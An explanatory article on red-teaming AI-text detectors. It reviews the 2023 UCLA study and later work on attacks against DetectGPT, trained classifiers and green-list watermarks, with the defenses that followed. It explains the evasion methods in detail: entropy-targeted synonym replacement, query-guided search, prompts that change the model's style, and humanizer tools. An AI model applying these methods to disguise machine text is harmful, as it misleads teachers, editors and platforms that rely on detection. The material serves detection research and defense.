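# Red Teaming Language Model Detectors with Language Models: attacks on AI-text detectors and watermarks

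## The 2023 study: its question, its detectors and its rules

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People do only slightly better than chance at telling model output from human writing, so teachers, editors and online platforms that want to know where a text came from have turned to software. A detector is a program that scores how likely it is that a machine wrote a text and flags the text if the score passes a set threshold. Some detectors pick up traces that language models leave unintentionally. Others look for a watermark, a statistical pattern that a model's developer has deliberately put into its word choices.

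A detector that recognizes unedited machine-written text may still fail once someone edits the text to fool it. In May 2023, six computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), Zhouxing Shi, Yihan Wang, Fan Yin, Xiangning Chen, Kai-Wei Chang and Cho-Jui Hsieh, tested how easily this happens in *Red Teaming Language Model Detectors with Language Models*. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The researchers used language models to replace words in machine-written text or change its style, and detection fell for every type of detector they tried. They published the final version in February 2024 in the journal *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*.

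In early 2023, researchers disagreed about how reliable detectors were. In January, *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) and *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) both reported strong results on unedited text. OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, was more cautious about the tool it announced in *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). In the company's tests, the tool caught 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones, and OpenAI warned that editing could defeat it. In March, *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) concluded that detectors could not reliably identify AI-generated text.

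### How to score a detector

The detection rate is the share of machine-written texts that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. Both depend on the score threshold for flagging a text, and lowering it raises both rates. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a detector scores a random machine text above a random human one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%. A detector below 50% tends to rate human writing as more machine-like than machine writing.

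A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still catch too few machine texts to be useful. Suppose four human texts score 1, 2, 3 and 7, and four machine texts score 4, 5, 6 and 8. The machine text scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible human-machine pairs, so the AUROC is 81%. A threshold of 3.5 catches all four machine texts but also flags one of the four human texts. Avoiding that false positive requires a threshold above 7, which catches only one machine text.

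For this reason, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, recommended fixing the false positive rate at 1% and reporting how much machine text a detector still catches. They thought even 1% was probably too high in practice. Shi and colleagues did this for the watermark. In one of their results before any attack, the two measures differed widely, with an AUROC of 88.9% and a detection rate of 22%. For DetectGPT they gave only the AUROC, because its detection rate was usually below 10% even before an attack. For OpenAI's classifier they kept the company's cutoffs and counted a text as caught if the tool rated it at least "possibly" machine-written.

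The AUROC is also the quantity in the main theoretical dispute of that spring. Sadasivan and colleagues proved a ceiling on the AUROC of any detector at all:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Here TV, the total variation distance, measures how much machine text differs statistically from human text, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a distance of 0.2 the best possible detector reaches 68%, and this limit falls toward 50% as models write more like people. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector can combine evidence from several samples from the same source, so any distance above zero is enough if it gets enough text. Both results can be true, but the second applies better to an account with hundreds of posts than to a single student essay. It is also unclear whether the distance shrinks steadily as models grow,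 since Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that their detector kept a high AUROC on the largest models then available to the public.

### Trained classifiers and likelihood tests

A trained classifier learns to sort texts from labeled examples. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes one that OpenAI built to detect text from GPT-2, its language model of that year. OpenAI took RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyze text rather than generate it, and trained it further on human web pages and GPT-2 output. In a test with 5,000 samples of each kind, it was about 95% accurate for the largest GPT-2. Accuracy rose with text length, passing 90% at around 70 English words. But such a classifier depends heavily on its training examples, and versions trained only on the output of small models did worse on the output of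 larger ones.

OpenAI's AI Text Classifier, released in January 2023, was meant to detect text from a wider range of models. OpenAI trained it on pairs of human and machine texts on the same topic, with the machine texts drawn from several developers' models. It required at least 1,000 characters of input. Shi and colleagues tested it in early July 2023, and OpenAI withdrew it on July 20, citing its low accuracy.

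DetectGPT needs no labeled examples. It relies on the fact that a language model assigns a probability to any text, and on a guess about where the model's own writing sits. A model tends to pick words it considers likely, so its text should lie near a local peak of probability, and almost any small change should lead downhill. Human text has no reason to sit on a peak, and changes to it can lead up or down. Mitchell and colleagues turned this into a test:

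1. A second model, T5, blanks out short spans until about 15% of the words are gone, and fills the gaps with words of its own. Repeating this gives up to 100 slightly altered copies.
2. The scoring model computes the log probability of the original and of each copy.
3. The program subtracts the copies' average from the original's value and divides by the spread among the copies. A large result points to a machine.

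The test reached an AUROC of 95% on news articles written by GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, compared with 81% for the best earlier method of its kind. Ideally, the text is scored with the same model that may have written it. Outsiders could not get the probabilities needed for this from ChatGPT, and Shi and colleagues scored all their texts with a smaller open model, GPT-Neo.

### The green-list watermark

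To watermark a model's text, the developer changes how the model writes so that a detector can identify the text by counting certain tokens. In the scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, for each new token, a keyed function turns the preceding token into the seed of a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list's share of the vocabulary, γ (gamma), is one half in all the UCLA tests.

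The simplest version forbids red tokens outright, which produces bad prose because "Obama" may be on the red list right after "Barack". The softer version, which Shi and colleagues tested, adds a fixed bonus δ (delta) to the model's raw score for each green token before it picks one. The bonus changes almost nothing where only one word fits, but it makes green tokens more likely where many words would do, so the watermark is mostly in those places.

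Anyone who holds the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without running the model. A person writing without the key will land on green about half the time, and the score z expresses how far a text of T tokens exceeds that:

z = (green tokens − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If a text has 100 tokens and γ = 0.5, chance alone would give 50 green tokens. The denominator is √25 = 5, so a text with 68 green tokens has z = 18/5 = 3.6. That is well above 2.33, the threshold that about 1% of human texts should exceed (a 1% false positive rate). Kirchenbauer and colleagues preferred a threshold of 4, which would miss this text but would wrongly flag only about 3 human texts in 100,000.

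Shi and colleagues set their threshold so that 1% of the human reference texts in the same test scored above it, rather than taking it from the formula. With 100 such texts, the threshold depends on the one or two highest-scoring ones, and a different 100 could have moved it noticeably.

The designers expected their watermark to be hard to remove. They imagined an attacker who knew the key and changed 200 tokens in a text of 1,000, all green. Each change can also turn the next token red, because it alters that token's list, so the attacker gains at most 400 red tokens. The remaining 600 green ones still give z = 6.3. From this they estimated that an attacker would have to change roughly a quarter of the tokens in a long text to remove the watermark. The UCLA tests used conditions that made the watermark harder to detect. They used the soft version, only the first 100 tokens of each text,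 and a δ of 1.0 or 1.5. In their own trial of the soft version, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had used 200 tokens and a δ of 2, and caught 98.4% of texts at the strict threshold. Shi and colleagues defended the weaker setting by arguing that a strong watermark hurts the quality of the writing.

### The rules of the attack

The texts were generated by GPT-2-XL (the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters), LLaMA-65B (an open model from Meta) and ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version). The prompts came from two datasets. For XSum, a collection of news articles, the model received the first sentence of an article and continued it. For ELI5, it answered questions that call for a long explanation. Shi and colleagues kept only examples whose human version had at least 1,000 characters and tested on 100 from each dataset, so one percentage point in a dataset's detection rate is one text. They tested the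 GPT-2 classifier on a separate set of GPT-2 output.

The attacker in these tests can see a detector's scores but not its inner workings. Query-free attacks do not use the scores on the text in question, while query-based attacks try many versions and use the scores to guide the search. The resulting text must still be a plausible answer to the original prompt and similar in quality to the unedited text. When the attacker replaces words, it can change at most 20% of them, leaving aside proper nouns and function words such as "the". Three paid raters judged 20 texts per dataset and method for fluency and plausibility on a scale from 1 to 3. Sixty ratings are enough to reveal gibberish but too few to reliably detect a small loss of quality.

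The study differs from earlier work in its rule about the helper, the language model that supplies the replacement words or the new instruction. Earlier attackers had used a helper that no detector covered. For example, Krishna and colleagues built DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter model for paraphrase attacks, which rewrite a whole passage. They trained it on 6.3 million pairs of passages with the same meaning but different wording, taken from different English translations of the same foreign novels. Two settings control how many words DIPPER changes and how much it reorders. At its strongest settings, it cut DetectGPT's detection rate on GPT-2-XL text from 70.3% to 4.6%, and the watermark's from 100% to 57.2%, both at a 1% false positive rate.

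Sadasivan and colleagues used much smaller rewriting models that anyone could download. One with 568 million parameters lowered the watermark detector's accuracy from 97% to 80%, as the share of green tokens fell from 58% to 44%. Another with 222 million parameters lowered accuracy to 57%, but it also made the text much rougher. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text, rose from 6.7 to 18.7.

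DIPPER has since become somewhat less effective. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, applied it once to machine-generated text and ran nine detectors on the result. The AUROC rose for five detectors, although the detection rate at 1% false positives fell for all nine. For Binoculars, a detector that compares the probabilities from two language models, the AUROC rose from 85.4% to 93.5%, while the detection rate fell from 74% to 68%. Shill and Nandi attribute the higher AUROCs to a signature that the rewriter itself leaves on the text.

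Krishna and colleagues noted that the rewriter in the 2023 paraphrase attacks has to be a different model from the watermarked one, because otherwise the paraphrase carries the watermark too. If every strong model had a watermark or some other detector, an attacker might have only weak models left, and detection might work. To find out whether it would, Shi and colleagues required the detector under attack to also cover the attacker's helper model, which could be the same model that wrote the text.

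| Model that wrote the text | Helper against DetectGPT | Helper against the watermark | Helper against a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | ChatGPT | LLaMA-65B | ChatGPT |
| LLaMA-65B | LLaMA-65B | LLaMA-65B | not tested |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | not possible | ChatGPT |

The watermark column has a gap because outsiders cannot add a watermark to ChatGPT, whose raw token scores they cannot reach.

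The rule restrained the attacker more against some detectors than others. Shi and colleagues call a model protected when some detector can recognize its normal output with high accuracy. ChatGPT barely met that definition under DetectGPT, which reached an AUROC of only 56.0% on its unedited XSum texts and 55.0% on its unedited ELI5 texts. The watermark tests were stricter, because the LLaMA-65B model that suggested the words wrote with the watermark switched on. But the green list at each position depends on the token before it, so a synonym that was green in the model's list of suggestions has only about an even chance of being green after a different word in the edited text.

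## Detectors without a watermark: replaced words, changed instructions and later defenses

A detector that works without a watermark can rely only on patterns in a model's writing, such as its tendency to choose likely words and its usual style. Shi and colleagues disrupted those patterns by replacing words in finished text and by changing the model's instructions so that it wrote differently from the start.

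### How the two attacks work

In the word-replacement attack, the helper model receives the passage and generates several substitutes for each eligible word. Earlier attacks took synonyms from fixed lists and then needed a second model to check whether each one fitted the sentence. A large language model does both at once. The attack could replace at most 20% of the eligible words, or about seven per text.

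The query-free version picks the words to replace at random. The query-based version uses an evolutionary search, which starts with ten copies of the text, each with different random replacements. It keeps the copies that the detector rates least machine-like, combines their replacements into new copies and repeats the process. The search queries the detector 70 times per text.

The instruction attack changes the prompt rather than the finished text, adding a request that the model imitate the style of a sample passage. Shi and colleagues used an automatic search over 50 training prompts to find a request and a passage that lower the detection rate. In each of five rounds, the program tried the least detectable outputs so far as sample passages, had ChatGPT reword the request, and kept the combination that the detector flagged least often. It rejected samples that the model copied from heavily.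 They then used the best combination for every prompt in the dataset, with no further queries. They ran a separate search for each dataset and used this attack only on ChatGPT text and OpenAI's classifier.

### DetectGPT: large falls, mostly from a low start

Random replacement was enough to push DetectGPT below the 50% of guessing for all three models, and the search pushed it much lower. The figures are AUROCs in percent:

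| Model and dataset | Before attack | Query-free replacement | Query-based replacement | DIPPER paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL, XSum | 84.4 | 25.9 | 3.9 | 35.2 |
| GPT-2-XL, ELI5 | 70.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 | 36.7 |
| ChatGPT, XSum | 56.0 | 25.6 | 4.5 | 34.6 |
| ChatGPT, ELI5 | 55.0 | 12.2 | 6.5 | 39.5 |
| LLaMA-65B, XSum | 59.3 | 25.5 | 9.9 | 49.0 |
| LLaMA-65B, ELI5 | 60.5 | 31.4 | 18.6 | 53.1 |

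This probably happens because DetectGPT tests whether a text sits at a local peak of probability. A synonym is usually less likely than the word the model chose, so the edited text no longer sits at a peak. Many of DetectGPT's own small changes then raise the probability instead of lowering it, and the text scores below ordinary human writing.

Paraphrasing with DIPPER weakened the detectors less than replacing words did, but Shi and colleagues ran DIPPER at a mild setting so that it changed about as many words as their own attack. The comparison therefore does not show that replacing words works better than full-strength paraphrasing.

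Only the GPT-2-XL rows show the attack defeating a detector that had worked. On text from ChatGPT and LLaMA-65B, DetectGPT was not far above guessing even before any words were changed, so there was little successful detection for the attack to defeat. Detectors' performance still commonly depends on which model wrote the text. Shill and Nandi found that Binoculars separated ChatGPT text from human text perfectly but reached an AUROC of only 43.0% on one setup of MPT, an older open model. For eight of their nine detectors, the model that wrote the text affected performance more than any attack did.

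An AUROC of 3.9%, among the lowest in the table, means that the attacked machine text scored lower than the human text in about 96 of 100 pairs. Scores that are wrong this consistently still separate the two kinds of text, so an AUROC near zero is better for a defender who can adapt than one near 50%. A defender who expected this attack could flag unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones, which might work well against it. Shi and colleagues did not test such a rule, and an attacker could evade it by stopping the search once the score reaches the normal human range, instead of driving it as low as possible. The rule would also wrongly flag more human texts unless the defender made both thresholds stricter.

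### Trained classifiers: one holds out against random changes

The RoBERTa classifier that OpenAI had trained to recognize GPT-2 text held up better than the other detectors. Of the machine texts it had caught before the attack, 2% escaped detection after query-free replacement, 4% after DIPPER and 68% after query-based replacement. Shi and colleagues suggest that the classifier had learned patterns specific to GPT-2, which random changes rarely remove.

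Shill and Nandi found a similar difference in 2026 when they replaced a median of 21% of the words with synonyms and held false positives at 1%. The detection rate of Binoculars, which relies on token probabilities, fell from 74% to 30%, while that of a more recent RoBERTa classifier fell only from 23% to 17%. They explain that machine text consists largely of high-probability words, so replacing them with less likely synonyms hurts a probability test most, whereas a classifier responds to word choice and style. But their attack did not use the detectors' scores. The jump from 2% to 68% in the older test suggests that a classifier's resistance to random synonyms is weak evidence that it will resist a guided search.

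OpenAI's AI Text Classifier gave way even to random replacement. These are its results on ChatGPT text:

| Attack | XSum AUROC | XSum detection rate | ELI5 AUROC | ELI5 detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 30% | 87.1% | 54% |
| Paraphrase by ChatGPT | 80.0% | 14% | 76.2% | 27% |
| Query-free replacement | 69.9% | 2% | 59.0% | 2% |
| Query-based replacement | 43.4% | 0% | 31.5% | 0% |
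| Changed instruction | 54.9% | 5% | 66.7% | 21% |

On XSum, the classifier missed 70 of the 100 texts before any attack, so the attacks could hide at most 30 more. The ELI5 results are stronger evidence because the classifier caught more than half of the unedited texts but almost none after random replacement. With 100 texts per dataset, the XSum detection rates of 2%, 0% and 5% are too close to rank the three attacks. On ELI5, the changed instruction was clearly the weakest of the three. It is more convenient, though, because once the search for the instruction is over, the attacker needs neither the detector nor a helper model for each new text.

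OpenAI withdrew the classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy and said it was looking for more effective ways to show where text comes from. It did not mention attacks. At launch, it had said that developers can retrain a classifier on successful attacks, but that it was unclear whether detection would have the advantage in the long run.

### What the human ratings can show

An attack that ruins the text is no threat. In the human ratings that Shi and colleagues collected, where 3 is the best score, ChatGPT text received these averages:

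| Method | XSum fluency | XSum plausibility | ELI5 fluency | ELI5 plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.79 | 2.76 | 2.78 | 2.87 |
| Query-free replacement | 2.58 | 2.68 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
| Query-based, against OpenAI's classifier | 2.49 | 2.68 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Query-based, against DetectGPT | 2.35 | 2.40 | 2.47 | 2.42 |
| Changed instruction | 2.67 | 2.66 | 2.73 | 2.56 |

Individual ratings typically varied by about half a point around these averages. Each average comes from 60 ratings, so a difference between two averages must be roughly 0.2 points before it is unlikely to be chance, and larger still given that three raters judged the same 20 texts. The gain in fluency on ELI5, from 2.78 to 2.83, could easily be chance. The search against DetectGPT lowered ratings by 0.31 to 0.45 points, which is probably a real loss. That search also produced the lowest AUROCs, making it the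 most effective attack on DetectGPT.

In one answer about television, the query-based attack changed "cable providers" to "Cablegram providers". Shi and colleagues argue that spammers can tolerate such errors because they do not need perfect text. The errors are a greater risk for a student submitting an essay.

Neither scale measured whether the text kept its original meaning. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026), an audit of "humanizers" (commercial tools that rewrite machine text to escape detection), points out that automatic similarity scores don't measure this either. A changed number or a missing name can make the text false while barely affecting the score.

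### Shared stress tests

Developers often tested detectors on texts they chose themselves, which made the results hard to compare. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, offered a common test with more than 6 million machine texts from 11 models, covering 8 domains and 11 kinds of attack. They ran 12 detectors on it and found them easy to fool. The attacks include synonyms, paraphrases, look-alike letters from other alphabets and invisible "zero-width" characters. *DetectRL* (Junchao Wu and colleagues, 2024) is smaller and applies its attacks to human texts too.

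Both benchmarks, DetectRL and RAID, can make a detector look more accurate than it is. Shill and Nandi point out that DetectRL chooses a new threshold for each condition, which hides any rise in false positives. They also found that a third of the texts labeled human in one of DetectRL's ready-made test sets were machine-written. RAID is usually scored by comparing attacked machine text with untouched human text, although human documents also contain invisible characters and formatting changes. When Shill and Nandi added zero-width characters to both kinds of text, a simple likelihood detector with a threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts flagged 98% of the human texts.

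### Cleaning text and training on attacks

Before scoring a text, software can undo character tricks by deleting invisible characters and turning look-alike letters back into ordinary ones. In Shill and Nandi's test, this exactly restored 97% of the documents with zero-width characters, and the detectors recovered their original performance. It restored none of the documents with synonyms, because a synonym is an ordinary word and the text doesn't show which word it replaced.

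Developers have therefore also trained detectors on attacked text. RADAR, by Hu, Chen and Ho (2023), trained its detector in competition with a paraphrasing model. OUTFOX, by Koike and colleagues (2024), gave a language model examples of attacked text in its prompt. *Iron Sharpens Iron*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), describes both as defenses against attacks known in advance. It introduces GREATER, which pairs a detector with an attacker that replaces the words most important to the detector's verdict. Both learn in the same training step, so the detector gets harder examples as it improves. Across 16 attacks, the average success rate against GREATER was 5.53%, only 0.67 percentage points lower than against the best earlier defense. This result is reported without a false positive rate, so it can't be compared with the detection rates above.

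RADAR performed poorly in a later evaluation by Shill and Nandi. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 24% of unattacked machine texts and 16% after synonym replacement. Its scores were stable under attack, but it missed most machine texts even without an attack. At the same threshold, it also flagged 61% of human texts cut to 50 words.

A detector from October 2026 does far better on the same benchmark. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 1.55 million texts, including attacked texts from RAID, and cleaned each new text before scoring it. At a 1% false positive rate on RAID's hidden test set, the classifier caught 96.98% of unattacked machine texts, 96.78% after synonym replacement and 89.61% after paraphrasing.

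The classifier's training data should stay uncleaned. Cleaning turned many attacked texts back into copies of their originals, and removing the duplicates took away examples the classifier needed to learn from. When trained on cleaned text but given uncleaned text to score, the classifier caught 11.05% of texts with look-alike letters and 1.12% of those with zero-width characters. Training on uncleaned text raised these rates to 85.78% and 73.80%, and also cleaning texts before scoring raised both to 96.98%.

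These results are better evidence about defending against the random version of the 2023 attack than the guided one. RAID's attacked texts date from 2024, so nobody could have tuned their synonyms to the scores of a detector built in 2026. The training data also contained the same kinds of attack as the test. On a separate set of meaning-preserving rewrites, the classifier averaged 83.5% accuracy across human and machine texts. Its strict detection rate varied by up to 10.68 points across three training runs of the same configuration.

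### Limiting the weight of single words

Another defense changes how the detector combines evidence, without changing its training. Detectors such as Binoculars average a score over all tokens, so a few very unlikely words can cancel the evidence from the rest of the text. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) limits how far any single token can pull the score toward "human", a technique called clipping. At a 5% false positive rate, replacing 20% of each machine text with randomly placed human passages lowered the detection rate of ordinary Binoculars from 92.0% to 58.8%, and that of Binoculars with clipping from 92.5% to 85.7%.

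The gain from clipping depends heavily on the kind of edit. Clipping did not improve Binoculars on RAID's paraphrases, and it added less than one percentage point on texts grouped by how much an attack had changed them. It also lowered detection of unedited text for five of the seven detectors in the first experiment.

The same work gives a theoretical limit for detection after editing. Suppose an editor may replace each token with probability ε. No detector can then work reliably if

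ε ≥ 1 − e^(−D)

D compares the model with the human style it most resembles. It is the logarithm of the largest ratio, across all tokens and contexts, of the model's probability for a token to the human writer's. If that ratio is 1.25, then e^(−D) = 1/1.25 = 0.8, and replacing 20% of the tokens can be enough to make the two sources identical. If the editor replaces fewer, some test can distinguish the sources given enough text, but the theorem does not give the amount needed. The limit assumes an editor who knows both sources perfectly. Real attackers lack that knowledge, but they only have to fool one detector, not every possible one.

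### Newer attacks and commercial detectors

Attack tools have improved along with the defenses. Shill and Nandi cite a 2026 rewriting model, trained by trial and error to evade detection, that cut the average detection rate to 0.1% at a 1% false-positive rate. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detection in Russian, cites another 2026 attack that succeeded 92% of the time on average against five detectors. It also cites a defense that adapts while scoring and raised results on attacked text from 24.1% to 90.5%. The study concludes that researchers still disagree about whether the weakness can be fixed.

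Text from current models is difficult for older detectors to identify, even without a humanizer. *Humanized but Still True?* tested five detectors, including Binoculars and RADAR, on human texts from US federal agencies and rewrites by current models. Only one detector reached an AUROC above 80%.

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested the commercial detectors Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero on research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 originals, which suggests a false positive rate of at most about 1% for such texts. A language model then polished the abstracts or wrote new ones from the articles. Pangram flagged 80.6% of these versions and GPTZero 55.8%. After one pass through a commercial humanizer, the rates fell to 1.5% and 4.0%. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanized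 abstracts were still scientifically accurate, so some may have been useless to a cheating author.

Pangram also flagged 64.4% of the abstracts that the model had only reworded from the human original, and GPTZero flagged 37.6%. At the threshold tested, an honest author who had a chatbot polish their own abstract was far more likely to be flagged than one who had a chatbot write the whole text and then used a humanizer.

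## The green-list watermark: what replaced words do to it, and sturdier designs since

An attacker without the key cannot tell which tokens in a watermarked text are green. Shi and colleagues therefore replaced words where the watermark was likely to be strongest.

### Replacing words where the model had a choice

A language model's prediction has high entropy at positions where many words would fit, because the model spreads its probability widely. Shi and colleagues used a T5 model to estimate the entropy at every position, then took the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy and replaced them with synonyms from the watermarked LLaMA-65B. The attack needs neither the key nor the detector's scores.

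Suppose the attacker replaces 20 green tokens in the earlier example, a 100-token text with 68 green tokens (z = 3.6). Although the helper is watermarked, its synonyms are green only about half the time once they follow different words. About 10 of the new words are green, so the total falls to 58 and z to 1.6. Each new word also changes the green list for the token after it. Among the 20 tokens that follow a replacement, the number of green ones falls from about 12 to about 10. This lowers the total to 56 and z to 1.2, well below the threshold of 2.33.

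A real attacker would also replace some red tokens. If only 16 of the 20 replaced tokens had been green, about 59 green tokens would remain, giving a z of 1.8, which is still too low to flag the text.

### How much detection survived

These are the results for the first 100 tokens of each text, with detection rates at a 1% false positive rate:

| Model and dataset | Strength δ | Detection rate before attack | After mild DIPPER paraphrase | After word replacement | AUROC after word replacement |
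|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL, XSum | 1.0 | 81% | 38% | 34% | 85.9% |
| GPT-2-XL, ELI5 | 1.0 | 72% | 34% | 33% | 86.9% |
| GPT-2-XL, XSum | 1.5 | 96% | 72% | 35% | 91.6% |
| GPT-2-XL, ELI5 | 1.5 | 91% | 67% | 47% | 91.5% |
| LLaMA-65B, XSum | 1.0 | 22% | 12% | 10% | 67.8% |
| LLaMA-65B, ELI5 | 1.0 | 70% | 45% | 34% | 79.6% |
| LLaMA-65B, XSum | 1.5 | 63% | 27% | 16% | 84.5% |
| LLaMA-65B, ELI5 | 1.5 | 95% | 72% | 61% | 91.8% |

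At a strength of 1.5, the attack lowered the detection rate by 34 to 61 percentage points, but the AUROC stayed above 84%. DetectGPT's AUROC had fallen below 50%, the level of random guessing.

Shi and colleagues concluded that watermarks were the sturdiest of the three types of detector, though they said the comparison was not strict. Their ranking leaves out the classifier for GPT-2 text, which lost only 2% of its detections to random replacement. They also never tested the watermark against a query-based attack, the kind of attack that defeated the GPT-2 classifier. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, later found that access to a public watermark detector helps an attacker remove the watermark.

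Other conditions made the watermark look weaker than it might be in use. The marks were faint and the texts short, and the fainter mark was hard to detect in LLaMA-65B's XSum texts even before the attack. The detection threshold was based on about 100 human texts, which may explain some uneven results. With a stronger mark, the detection rate after the attack rose only from 34% to 35% on GPT-2-XL's XSum texts, but from 34% to 61% on LLaMA-65B's ELI5 texts.

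The edited texts were also not always good enough to use. Raters scored them about 0.2 points lower for fluency than the unedited watermarked text on both datasets, a borderline statistically significant difference. In a published example about breast cancer research, one edited sentence contains the words "usually is not can be treated". The attack also changed "breast cancer" to "bone cancer", which made the passage false.

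### Longer texts and better counting

Replacing a fixed share of the words weakens the mark without erasing it, so a longer text can make up for the loss. In the worked example, 56% of the tokens were still green. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the same share gives z = 3.8 instead of 1.2. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, give a formula for the length a detector needs. If tokens are green more often than chance by a fraction ε, the expected z reaches the threshold after

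T = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ)

tokens. A green share of 56% instead of 50% means ε = 0.12. The detector then needs about 380 tokens for a threshold of 2.33 and about 1,100 for the stricter threshold of 4.

Their experiments used a strength of 2 and a green list covering a quarter of the vocabulary. When GPT-3.5 or DIPPER paraphrased the text, the AUROC was above 85% at 200 tokens and above 90% at 600. Paraphrases tend to reuse phrases and long words from the original, and these still carry the mark. Human volunteers were better at removing the watermark than the two models, but the detector could still usually find it after about 800 tokens, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Many texts are shorter than that, and GPT-3.5 sometimes cut a long passage by more than half when paraphrasing.

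Longer text helps detection less when the watermark is weak. In *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text*, Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani (2026) tested 1,500-token book passages with a watermark strength of 1.5. The standard green-token count had an AUROC of only 74.2% after one rewrite by a language model and 66.8% after eight.

Mansouri and colleagues improved these results without changing the watermark. Their detector counts green tokens in many short windows, because a rewrite often leaves the watermark intact in some places and destroys it in others. It then paraphrases the text again and measures how much each window's score varies, since watermarked text should have steadier scores than human text. A trained classifier combines the measurements. The AUROC rose to 96.1% after one rewrite and 91.2% after eight. At a 1% false positive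 rate, the detector caught 84% of texts after one rewrite and 64% after eight, while the standard count caught 42% and 24%.

This method also works on text that already carries a green-list watermark. However, it is slower than counting and needs training data. In the tests, the number of extra paraphrases depended on how often someone had already rewritten the text, which would be unknown in real use.

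### A fixed green list or a fixed key sequence

Unigram, a variant of the green-list watermark, uses the same green list at every position, so replacing a token can change only that token's color, not the next one's as well. In the worst case, the mark withstands twice as many edits. The typical gain is smaller, and in the worked example 58 green tokens would remain instead of 56. A fixed list should also weaken the UCLA attack if the helper model uses the same list, because the green words it suggests would stay green wherever the attacker puts them. Shi and colleagues did not test this.

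In *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs on texts of up to 300 tokens. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught 90.4% to 98.2% of paraphrased Unigram texts and 78.2% to 86.0% of paraphrased texts with the ordinary green list. But Unigram's list never changes, which makes it the easiest for an outsider to learn. Outsiders can learn a green list by observing which words a model uses unusually often, and they need less text when the list depends on fewer preceding tokens.

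*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) replaced the lists with a long sequence of secret random numbers that guides the model's choices in order. The detector looks for the best alignment between the text and the sequence, so it still works when words are inserted or deleted. With two base models, it could detect the mark from 35 tokens even after random edits to 40% to 50% of them. With Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, it detected only about 25% of responses, whose median length was around 100 tokens. Such responses leave the model less freedom to choose words, which any watermark in word choices depends on.

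### Watermarks tied to meaning

A paraphrase can replace nearly every token and keep the meaning, so semantic watermarks mark whole sentences. They turn each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. SemStamp, an early design from 2024, uses the preceding sentence to choose a permitted region in the space of possible embeddings. The model then generates candidates for the next sentence until one has an embedding in that region.

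Synonyms should rarely move a sentence out of its region, but paraphrasers also split and merge sentences. Each split or merge alters the context that determines the next region, so one split can destroy the evidence in several sentences. *AliMark* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that most GPT-3.5 paraphrases changed the number of sentences. At a 1% false positive rate, SemStamp's detection rate after such paraphrasing was 17.0% on book texts and 12.7% on web texts.

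AliMark instead gives each sentence a block of bits from one long secret sequence. The model writes 64 candidates for every sentence and keeps one whose embedding encodes as many of those bits as possible. The detector tries merging and splitting sentences, then looks for the alignment with the secret sequence that needs the fewest corrections. In the same test, AliMark caught 60.2% of the book texts and 36.0% of the web texts.

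*SAMARK* (Huo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) removes the dependence on sentence order. The method keeps every sentence of a response in the same secret region, and the detector checks whether the sentences point in the same direction with unusual consistency. When GPT-4.1-mini rewrote book texts after being told to avoid the original words, the detection rate was 88.1%, compared with 57.5% for the next-best method and 34.4% for the green list. SAMARK also withstood single-word replacement better than earlier semantic watermarks. But the model has to write about 47 tokens for every token it delivers.

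*PASA* (Ai and He, 2026) avoids most of that overhead by working with tokens instead of sentences. It sorts the vocabulary into four groups of related meaning. For each new token, a keyed random draw usually selects a group, and the model picks a word from it. The draw depends on the groups of the preceding tokens, not on the tokens themselves. A synonym usually belongs to the same group as the word it replaces, so the substitution changes neither the match at that position nor the later draws.

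After a T5 model replaced at least 30% of the tokens, PASA's detection rate was 93.0%, compared with 73.5% for the ordinary green list and 94.0% for the older method of Kuditipudi and colleagues. Against DIPPER, PASA detected 54% to 59% of texts, the green list 31% to 48% and the older method 12% to 41%. PASA adds little time to generation, but its detector must run a small language model that splits text into tokens the same way as the model that wrote it.

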